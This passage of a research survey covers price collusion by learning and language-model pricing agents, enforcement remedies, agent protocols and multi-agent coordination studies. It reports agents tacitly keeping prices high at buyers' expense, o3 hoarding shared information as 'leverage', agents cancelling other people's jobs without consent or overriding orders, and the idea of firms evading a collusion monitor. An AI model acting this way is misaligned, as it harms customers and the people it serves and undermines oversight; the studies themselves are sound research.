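Agents from different makers seldom train together, so results for newly matched agents matter more for a home than results for established pairs. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents that had learned in separate sessions, the collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The agents kept learning and recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

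Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made the same switch of partners with learning turned off. Their index, which uses prices instead of profits, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Even agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price failed to maintain it when paired with each other, because each agent's responses to other prices suited only its old partner. Similarly, a heating agent and an energy-saving agent that had settled on 19.5 degrees over a winter might stop keeping to that temperature when one company updated its software.

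In both tests, the new partner was another Q-learning agent with the same design. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) put algorithms and human sellers in the same market. With two sellers, prices stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three, algorithms weakened competition if most sellers used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

The time learning takes is another obstacle. Sessions in the 2020 experiment typically took hundreds of thousands of periods or more to settle, with an average of 850,000 at mid-range settings. A heating agent that makes a decision every 15 minutes would take about 24 years to make 850,000 decisions. However, prices begin to rise much earlier. Companies can also train agents in simulation first, although what an agent learns there may not suit its eventual partner.

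Q-learning may also be the wrong algorithm to worry about. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that it is especially common in real pricing. Other methods can also reach high prices faster. According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Frick (2026) did so with much shorter training by using a type of deep learning. Language models have reached high prices within a few dozen periods.

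### Petrol stations and online shops

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became available.

A station might adopt the software for reasons that also affect its profit, so simply comparing stations with and without it could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it. They measured the margin, the gap between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

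An earlier working paper from Assad and the same group gives these estimates:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| All stations with a competitor nearby | +9% |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | +28% |

Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. If better demand prediction explained the increase, these stations should have seen one too, and so should a station that adopted the software when its competitor had not. This suggests that the increase came from the interaction between two programs.

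The German study provides less evidence about how programs from different makers interact. Harrington (2024) notes that many of the stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, so some local rivals may have been running the same product. He also quotes a later version of the study, which extends the result to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted pricing software. The data can't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts, failed to explore other prices or did something else.

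*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online retail by Musolff, found that sellers cut their prices by 16.93% when they began using automated repricing tools, and that market prices fell by 9.67%. The companies that make these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs, and competitors often did. People designed this strategy, so the agents didn't find cooperation by themselves, but it works between sellers that have never been in contact.

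A difference in pricing speed can also raise prices. According to Lee's summary, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology than others, prices rise for all of them. A shop that changes its prices once a week has little reason to cut them if a rival's software will match the cut within the hour. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that a single firm with a superior algorithm can set off such a rise without any collusion. In the German result, by contrast, a single adopter had no effect. The effect of mixing agents seems to depend on how they differ, and pairing a fast agent with a slow one may raise prices more than pairing a learning agent with a person who sets prices by hand.

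### Agreements and parallel prices

Competition law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it is far more lenient towards sellers who arrive at the same high price by watching each other. Calvano and colleagues say this is because authorities have regarded such tacit collusion as extremely difficult for people to achieve, and because it is hard to find a remedy. For example, a court can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices.

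The first reason weakens if software makes tacit collusion easier. But the best-known American case, against RealPage, is closer to one about exchanging information. RealPage sells software that landlords use to set rents, and according to Keppo and colleagues, the Justice Department targeted information-sharing as a way for landlords to coordinate. Supporters of such software point to evidence, cited by Fisher (2025), that it makes rents respond faster to market conditions, which can mean lower rents in a downturn.

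Amazon's repricing tools don't obviously fit the RealPage pattern. The Sling, a publication on competition policy, says that sellers get their own data and limited information about competitors, with no apparent sharing of sensitive data. Yet the tools' makers advertise that the tools avoid price wars and look for chances to raise prices.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulation of its market, which they could not do with a human manager. They would need the rivals' algorithms as well. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their agents one at a time against nine scripted opponents, the price index averaged 0.155. The same agents reached 0.67 only with their own training partners.

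## When the sellers are language models from different makers

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning sellers because their makers have already trained them on huge amounts of text, including economics textbooks. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same two-seller market for runs of 300 periods. A heating agent that decides every 15 minutes would make 300 decisions in about three days.

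In each period, GPT-4 received its unit cost, both sellers' prices for the past 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It wrote plans and insights for its next turn and then set a price. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a computer. The sellers couldn't exchange messages. GPT-4's main instruction was to maximise the user's profit in the long run.

Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions. In the "profit wording", they added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". In the "undercutting wording", they suggested trying "risky or aggressive options" and told the agent that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more.

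They ran each version 21 times and measured prices over the last 50 periods. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With the undercutting wording, the average was 1.69, about halfway to the monopoly price of 1.93. The profit wording led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and the sellers' joint profit came close to the maximum. When asked whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, agents with either wording said yes in all 20 trials, so the undercutting wording hadn't given them new information.

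In February 2026, two copies of the newer GPT-5.2 charged an average of 1.79 with the profit wording. Other models charged less. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit wording again produced higher prices, but only about 5% of runs with that wording exceeded the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level.

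### Plans that warn of price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in GPT-4's plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents given the profit wording.

A model's written reasoning may not drive its choices, so the researchers tested the link. They rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and had it set the price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. When the inserted sentence recommended undercutting, prices were 0.038 lower. Erasing the insights can't explain changes in opposite directions, so the plans do influence prices. The effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

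In practice, the agents also responded mildly to price cuts. With the profit wording, when one seller's price was 0.10 lower, the other's next price was about 0.01 lower on average. With the undercutting wording, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with sellers rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, but responses this small would do little to deter a price cut.

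### Changing one thing at a time

Keppo and colleagues tested several differences between sellers one at a time. Most of their agents used a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), based on DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones a factor of 0, which meant ignoring future profits. They ran each combination ten times. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

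Keppo and colleagues compare every result with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, and the same demand formula gives 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The last column of the table uses these figures.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
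| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% | 8% |
| One large model, one small model | 1.78 | 21% | 21% |
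| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged 2.00, the price a monopolist controlling all three would choose. With five sellers, prices never converged, so Keppo and colleagues conclude that the sellers failed to collude. But even the lowest of the five final prices averaged about 15% above the competitive level.

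Impatience lowered prices, as the patience condition predicts, but a milder instruction had almost no effect. When Fish and colleagues told both GPT-4 sellers that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction. Even a patient seller prefers money sooner, so the instruction may not have made the sellers much less patient.

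Unequal information weakened coordination because one seller couldn't respond to the other. In a typical run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. Its rival tried a higher price, got no response and settled at 1.55.

The results with Q-learners are harder to interpret because each Q-learner had trained only with another Q-learner. Calvano and colleagues found that even agents of the same design lose most of their collusive profit when they meet a new partner, so the low prices may come from unfamiliarity rather than from the difference in learning method. A thousand periods is also very little time for a Q-learner to adapt.

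The large and small models came from the same family, with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters. Together, they took 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for two large models, but reached almost the same price.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, while a patient and an impatient one charged 2.00. The researchers treat the lower price as a sign of weaker collusion. But if both sellers charge 2.31, each earns 0.239, barely more than the competitive profit of 0.223. If both charge 2.00, each earns 0.333, close to the monopoly profit of 0.337. The difference in patience therefore lowered prices for buyers and probably raised the sellers' profits.

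### Four makers in one market

Lee compared the cheapest models from four makers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Each market had four sellers and lasted 200 periods. Four markets used a single model, six had two sellers from each of two makers, and one had a seller from every maker. Lee ran each of these 11 markets 20 times.

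The table shows results for the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those periods. The third column gives the collusion index a mixed market would have if it matched the average of its models' single-model markets.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average of the models' own markets | Average price | Settled runs, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
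| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

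GPT's index is negative because its prices usually drifted far above the monopoly level of 2.05, not because its sellers competed. Buyers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel charging the monopoly price.

In every run, all Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all Claude sellers at 2.50. Both are round numbers and could serve as focal points. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped falling. After that, Gemini sellers changed their price in 8% of periods and Claude sellers in 3%, and both responded to a new undercut with their own cut only about one time in five. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of what it would have under competition.

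These prices seem more likely to be high because they stopped falling early than because sellers threatened to punish price cuts. This fits the GPT-4 sellers' mild responses and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's doubts about punishment among Q-learners.

Mixing makers did not reliably lower the index. It averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with Gemini tended to score higher than expected from the same models' single-model markets, while those with Claude but not Gemini scored lower. None of the individual effects was significant on Lee's main statistical test after correcting for testing seven markets at once. The effect for Gemini and GPT changed direction between two batches of runs collected on consecutive days.

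The evidence is strongest for the market with one seller from each maker, where the effect also passes a second test after the same correction. Buyers in that market benefited almost as much as they would under competition. With only one Gemini seller, the other three sellers pulled the price down before it could settle at a high level.

GPT sellers also made markets unstable. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. GPT sellers kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals kept reacting.

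### The price leader earns less

A price leader is a seller whose price the others use as a guide. Lee draws on economic models in which the leaders keep the price high and lose customers to followers who charge slightly less. The followers benefit from the high price without having to limit their own sales.

In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. If all four held those prices, the demand formula would give these results:

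| | Price | Share of customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Gemini seller | 1.85 | 19.6% | 0.167 |
| Each DeepSeek seller | 1.79 | 25.0% | 0.197 |

Gemini earns less than DeepSeek but about twice the competitive profit of 0.082, so leading can still be worthwhile. It would earn more, 0.178, by matching DeepSeek's price if DeepSeek didn't cut again, but Gemini had largely stopped responding.

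Across the two-maker markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with one seller from each maker, but the figures for that market show Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek. A similar pattern appeared between sellers from the same maker when Fish and colleagues paired two GPT-4 sellers, one with the profit wording and one with the undercutting wording. The seller with the profit wording charged more, but the one with the undercutting wording earned more.

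A leader can also take the follower's advantage for itself. Keppo and colleagues paired a large model with a small one. In a typical run, the large model kept a steady price until the small one settled near that price, then moved to 1.75 while the small one stayed at about 1.80.

### Same maker, different set-up

Mixed pairs also coordinated in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two firms decided how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Firms can collude in such a market by dividing it so that each concentrates on one product. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe). Pairs using the same model averaged 2.80 to 3.20, and pairs from different makers averaged 2.93 to 3.60.

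How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which the cheaper seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices down to about cost. When both agents set a new price every period after reading the full history of both sellers' prices, they kept prices high. When both agents read only a summary and updated a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 periods, they moved towards the competitive price.

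When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two approaches, the agent with the full history could set a high price while its rival learned to charge slightly less. In this market, that left the first agent with no sales, so it cut its price from time to time to win some and later raised it again. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost without ever settling.

The language models also outperformed many simpler learning programs, partly by undercutting them while those programs were still trying out different prices. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that used their rival's price to work out what they would have earned at every possible price.

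These results help explain why Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile while Lee finds no average effect from mixing makers. Making one seller impatient removes its reason to keep prices high, and hiding its rival's prices makes it harder to respond to them. Both changes lowered prices. Changing the model's maker or size doesn't necessarily do either. It may change the opening price or how soon the seller stops adjusting, which can push prices up or down. A different learning method can disrupt coordination at first, but the experiments were too short to show whether the agents would eventually adapt to each other.

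### Instructions, fines and new competitors

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but the results conflict. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini this instruction, the average price for two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, well below the competitive price and barely above the cost of 1. A company would therefore give up profit by adding the instruction, and an outsider might not be able to check whether it had done so.

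In the quantity market, a written ban made little difference overall. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without the ban and 44% with it. GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with the ban. One possible reason is that an agent setting prices can obey the ban by charging less, while an agent choosing quantities has to recognise that specialising in one product may divide the market.

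Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested outside enforcement. A program checked the firms' output for signs of market division. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm. The firms saw their current status in each round and could return to good standing. The researchers reason that such a system deters collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that collusion triggers a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round. If colluding earns an extra 100 and the program catches it half the time, the penalty has to cost at least 200.

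Enforcement reduced severe collusion to 5.6% of runs. The threat alone wasn't enough, since the program warned or penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. The program looked for much the same patterns the researchers used to score collusion, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to avoid those patterns while still keeping prices high.

Garra compared three remedies in a market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second reduced a seller's profit according to how much it had overcharged and how likely a regulator would be to notice. The sellers saw only the lower profit, not the rule. The third added another seller that chose random prices around 1.47. The index in this table uses prices instead of profits.

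| Remedy | Average price, profit wording | Index, profit wording | Index, undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Reduced profit | 1.51 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The third seller had the largest effect, partly through ordinary competition, which lowered the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.38. Even after allowing for that, the two language models charged too little to maximise their own profits. The ranking is tentative because there were only seven runs for each wording and remedy. Still, in both this study and the quantity market, changing what sellers earned worked better than adding words to their prompts.

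### From prices to thermostats

Agents in a home or office also repeatedly respond to what happens, so some of these patterns could appear there. A default setting could have a lasting effect, as opening prices did. If one agent starts the heating at 23 degrees and both agents stop adjusting once the setting seems stable, the home may stay warmer than either agent's instructions require. An agent that keeps making small changes towards another's setting could prevent the temperature from settling, as GPT did with prices. A small change in the wording of one company's instructions could change how its agent treats all the others.

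Agents in a shared home or workplace don't always have the same incentives as sellers, however. Sellers can all gain from higher prices, because buyers pay them. But if a heating agent is set to keep a room at 21 degrees and an energy-saving agent is set to keep it at 18, no temperature meets both targets. They can compromise on 19.5 or take turns, but neither is collusion. The market results apply more directly when agents can both gain at someone else's expense, as when two coding agents approve each other's poor work.

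Sellers also see each other's prices and their own profit after every round, while a home agent may have to wait for a monthly bill or a resident's complaint to learn whether its choice was good. Many office tasks, such as editing a report, have no single number that agents could raise or lower together.

Each seller also controls its own price, so one can lead at 1.85 while the other follows at 1.79. Agents that share a thermostat control the same setting, so each agent's change replaces the other's. The buyers in these experiments are only a demand formula, while residents and colleagues can object, change an agent's instructions or switch it off.

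## Agents that talk: mixed teams, and one agent per person

The sellers in the pricing experiments had to infer everything from each other's prices. Coordinating is often easier for agents that can exchange messages. If one of two scheduling agents writes "I'll book 10:00", the other does best by booking 10:00 too, and the first then has no reason to book anything else. Both can rely on the message even if neither trusts the other.

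Messages also let agents divide work. A car charger and a tumble dryer on one circuit need to run at different times, and their agents can agree in one exchange which goes first.

Suppose one of the two assistants that share a hot-water tank promises to ask for only a little water, and the other believes it and does the same. The first still scores 8 by breaking its promise and 6 by keeping it. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they bind nobody and don't change anyone's score by themselves. Cheap talk is enough to agree on a meeting time, but a promise about hot water needs backing, such as a record that both assistants check the next day.

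### Two protocols and a car charger

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools such as a calendar or a charger. A program called an MCP server lists each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. The agent picks a tool and sends the inputs, and the server carries out the action and returns the result.

Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other, and heise's *For fair competition* describes it as a complement to MCP. Each agent publishes an agent card that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that other agents read the card and delegate tasks to the agent that published it. According to *A2A Protocol*, an online summary of the standard, the card has a fixed location on the agent's web server so other agents can find it.

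Suppose a resident's assistant wants the car charged by morning, and the electricity supplier's agent controls the charger. The exchange might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads the supplier agent's card and finds "plan car charging" among its skills | A2A |
| 2 | The assistant asks for a charge of 80% by 07:00 | A2A |
| 3 | The supplier's agent opens a task and asks whether charging may start before 22:00 | A2A |
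| 4 | The assistant replies that it may not | A2A |
| 5 | The supplier's agent calls the charger's scheduling tool and sets a start time of 00:30 | MCP |
| 6 | The supplier's agent marks the task as complete and returns the schedule | A2A |

The assistant never sees step 5. In a similar worked example, the Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A does not describe what the other company's agent does internally.

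Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open software projects, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A two months later. The first stable version came out in March 2026 and added signed agent cards. More than 150 organisations had joined by then or soon after, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. The founding group included Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP, so agents that support A2A are probably more common in offices than in homes.

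A signature can show who issued an agent's card, but not that the agent is competent or honest. The supplier's agent might choose an hour that suits the supplier better than the resident. Agents may also interpret the same message differently. "By 07:00" could mean the time the car leaves or the latest time to stop charging, and a protocol can deliver the message without settling which.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) add in *The Collaboration Gap* that nobody can write a protocol for every situation in advance, or force agents controlled by different parties to use one. They therefore tested how well agents can coordinate in ordinary language.

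### Half a maze each

Davidson and colleagues gave two agents copies of the same 6-by-6 maze. Each copy hid about half the squares, but every square was visible in at least one copy. The agents had up to 50 messages to find a route, and both had to agree to each move. Their score is (a − b)/a, where a is the number of steps in the shortest route and b is the number of steps left to the goal when they finish. A pair that finishes two steps from the goal, when the shortest route is eight steps, scores 0.75.

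Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when a single agent had both half-maps. In one failure, one copy of Grok 3 gave coordinates as row then column, and the other read them as column then row. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same in either order, so the mismatch wasn't obvious.

In mixed pairs, it mattered who spoke first.

| First to speak | Second to speak | Average score |
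|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |

OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its coordinates, listing every square it could see and asking about the hidden ones. GPT-4.1 mini roughly described what lay next to the start and suggested a move. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied GPT-4.1 mini's looser style and planned only a step or two ahead.

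A single opening message from o3 substantially helped two weaker agents, even after another copy of the weaker model replaced o3. The message can't have revealed the route, because o3 had seen only half the maze. Bringing o3 in later helped less.

Mixing makers did not by itself hurt performance. Davidson and colleagues paired everyday models from four companies: Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Mixed pairs averaged 0.74 and pairs of copies 0.67. Much of the difference came from Grok 3 mini, which challenged its partners' mistakes. When Gemini insisted that an open square was a wall, Grok pointed out that Gemini's own map showed otherwise, and Gemini corrected itself. But two weak models from different makers, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored only 0.28 to 0.32 together, less than either scored with a copy of itself.

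These models are mostly from 2025. Agents in a maze can check their claims against one correct map, but two assistants arguing over whether the flat is "warm enough" have nothing like that to check against.

### Six per cent of the reward

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested longer cooperation with ALEM, a survival game in which a team explores, trades, crafts tools, builds and fights. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one agent starts a job and a teammate has to finish it within a short time.

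Thirteen models averaged about 6% of the attainable reward when each played in a team of its own copies, without training in the game. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 18% at the easiest setting and 15% at the hardest.

Skill at the game did not guarantee teamwork. At the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward available for ordinary tasks but only 4.2% of the reward for coordinated ones. Gemini earned 13.8% on ordinary tasks and 17.5% on coordinated ones.

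Tessera and colleagues then stopped the agents from sending messages. Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and the score of Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. Removing messages did much less harm to performance on ordinary tasks, where Gemma's score rose slightly. It also hurt coordination more than removing the agents' private notes or reducing their reasoning did.

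One mixed team combined Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B. In teams made up of copies of a single model, these models scored 15.4%, 8.6% and 8.0% overall, an average of 10.7%. The mixed team scored within 0.1 percentage points of that average. A team of three different Gemma models also scored close to its members' average. If the same holds in an office, an employee with the best agent on the market will get less out of it when the job depends on colleagues' weaker agents.

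### When helping is free

Agents may also fail to pass on what they know. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed every ordinary reason for withholding information. Each of ten copies of a model held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public list showed who held what. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept it. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

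Yadav and colleagues compared the models with a simple program that always asked, answered and submitted. The program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The models played under three conditions: normally, with software making all their requests, and with software answering all the requests.

| Share of the program's 204 tasks | Normal play | Requests automatic | Answers automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
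| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

o3 did almost everything right when answers were guaranteed, so it understood the task. But it completed only 15% when requests were guaranteed, which means its copies weren't sending each other what they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for it and at submitting finished work.

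The agents' private reasoning supports this interpretation. In about 39% of its notes, o3 mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece a "great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did this in their notes.

o3-mini's results are harder to explain. It answered 95% of requests in normal play, yet its score fell by two-thirds when software made the requests. The large number of automatic requests may have changed its behaviour, in which case the 17% overstates how much it normally withholds.

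Different models needed different remedies. A three-line rule (ask for everything you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) doubled GPT-5 mini's output. Paying the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the maximum. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped o3 a little but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

Each group used a single model, so the study doesn't show how o3 and Gemini would treat each other. The two automatic conditions suggest that an agent like o3 would do very well among partners that always answer, while those partners would keep waiting for its replies.

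### How one word wins

Agents that talk regularly also need shared terms, which they can develop without anyone choosing them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. Randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters but had no information about the wider population.

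With all four models tested, the agents ended up all using one letter. In a two-letter version, an agent running Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99% of the time after a match and switched 97% of the time after a mismatch, so a letter that happens to match a few times spreads.

The population could develop a preference that no single agent had at the start, which a company would miss if it tested its agent alone. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose Q and M about equally often. After two mismatches in which an agent had played M and then Q, it chose M next 85% of the time. After two mismatches in which it had played Q and then M, it chose Q next only 45% of the time. M then had an advantage in later encounters.

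A few agents that never change their letter can overturn an established convention. In experiments with people, this takes around 25% of the group. Among the models, it took anywhere from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six such agents among 24 replaced the existing convention after 162 interactions.

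Researchers dispute how much of this is a true social process. Barrie and Törnberg argued that the models recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they asked described the game as having one partner. Agents that stuck to their first successful letter, as the models recommended, would leave the population divided, and no minority could get them to switch.

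*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises two further, more serious objections. The game rewards agents for matching, so it can't show which conventions they would form without that reward. The paper also cites simulations in which large populations of a given model always settle on the same word, which makes the result look more like a built-in preference than a convention. In the benchmark study, agents running five of the models even matched from the first interaction, because they shared a habit of choosing the first name on the list.

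In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the reward and put different models in the same group. They filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label, using a different label for each model, then let randomly chosen agents say a label to one another. In all seven model families, the most capable model's label won most often. When 12 agents of a larger Claude model met 12 of a smaller one, the larger model's label won 81% of the time. With three models of similar size from different families, no label clearly dominated.

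Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models more consistently repeat whatever is most common in their memory, so a few contrary messages sway them less.

These populations are much bigger than a household, so the percentages don't carry over directly. But if one company's assistant always uses "eco" to mean that nobody is home, and the others adapt to what they hear, they will probably start using it that way too, even if another word would be clearer.

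### One agent each, or one for everybody

In most of these experiments, the agents had the same goal. In a home or office, they often serve different people, who may want the same car or meeting room. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each person their own agent to having one agent serve everyone. It used 77 scenarios in four settings, and the agents' instructions didn't include a shared goal.

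The table shows results for three of the settings, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. The first two rows show the value of the finished work as a share of the maximum possible value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got another.

| Setting | One agent for everybody | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|
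| Computing budget shared by 4 to 16 researchers | 64% and 32% | 30% and 12% |
| Code changes from 4 developers before a deadline | 92% and 93% | 81% and 78% |
| Full clinic with 17 to 52 agents for callers | 84.3% and 74.2% | 70.5% and 65.3% |

In the computing setting, more agents did nothing in bigger groups. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Groups with such interference usually finished more valuable work, though the people whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk presumably didn't benefit.

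Direct messages didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases without them and 69.5% with them. Agents without direct messages could still read and write shared patient notes, so they could work from what was recorded there.

The single agent's advantage of seeing every request explains only part of the gap. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Often the agent that made the booking had them too, but chose a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Telling every agent to insist on a same-day booking, use information from other callers and finish before ending the call raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's.

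The fourth setting is closest to a home. Personal assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people arranged a food order, a restaurant booking or a trip. One person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team did.

The agent that placed the order had usually received the request but often had not read it. Across four models, the request reached the agent's inbox in 94% to 99% of completed orders, but the agent could see it when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Agents also changed the order against the person's wishes at least once in 65% to 77% of runs. Claude Opus 5, which judged both its own runs and Sonnet 5's, flagged an agent's unsupported claim about a person in more than half of them.

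Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Claude runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the check. Letting only one lead agent place the order made almost no difference, but in the computing setting, adding a lead agent that ranked the jobs by value helped a great deal.

Each of these teams ran on one model. A mixed group could be less fair. If GPT agents cancel other people's jobs and Opus 5 agents never do, Opus users would probably lose more of theirs.

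### A job that belongs to nobody

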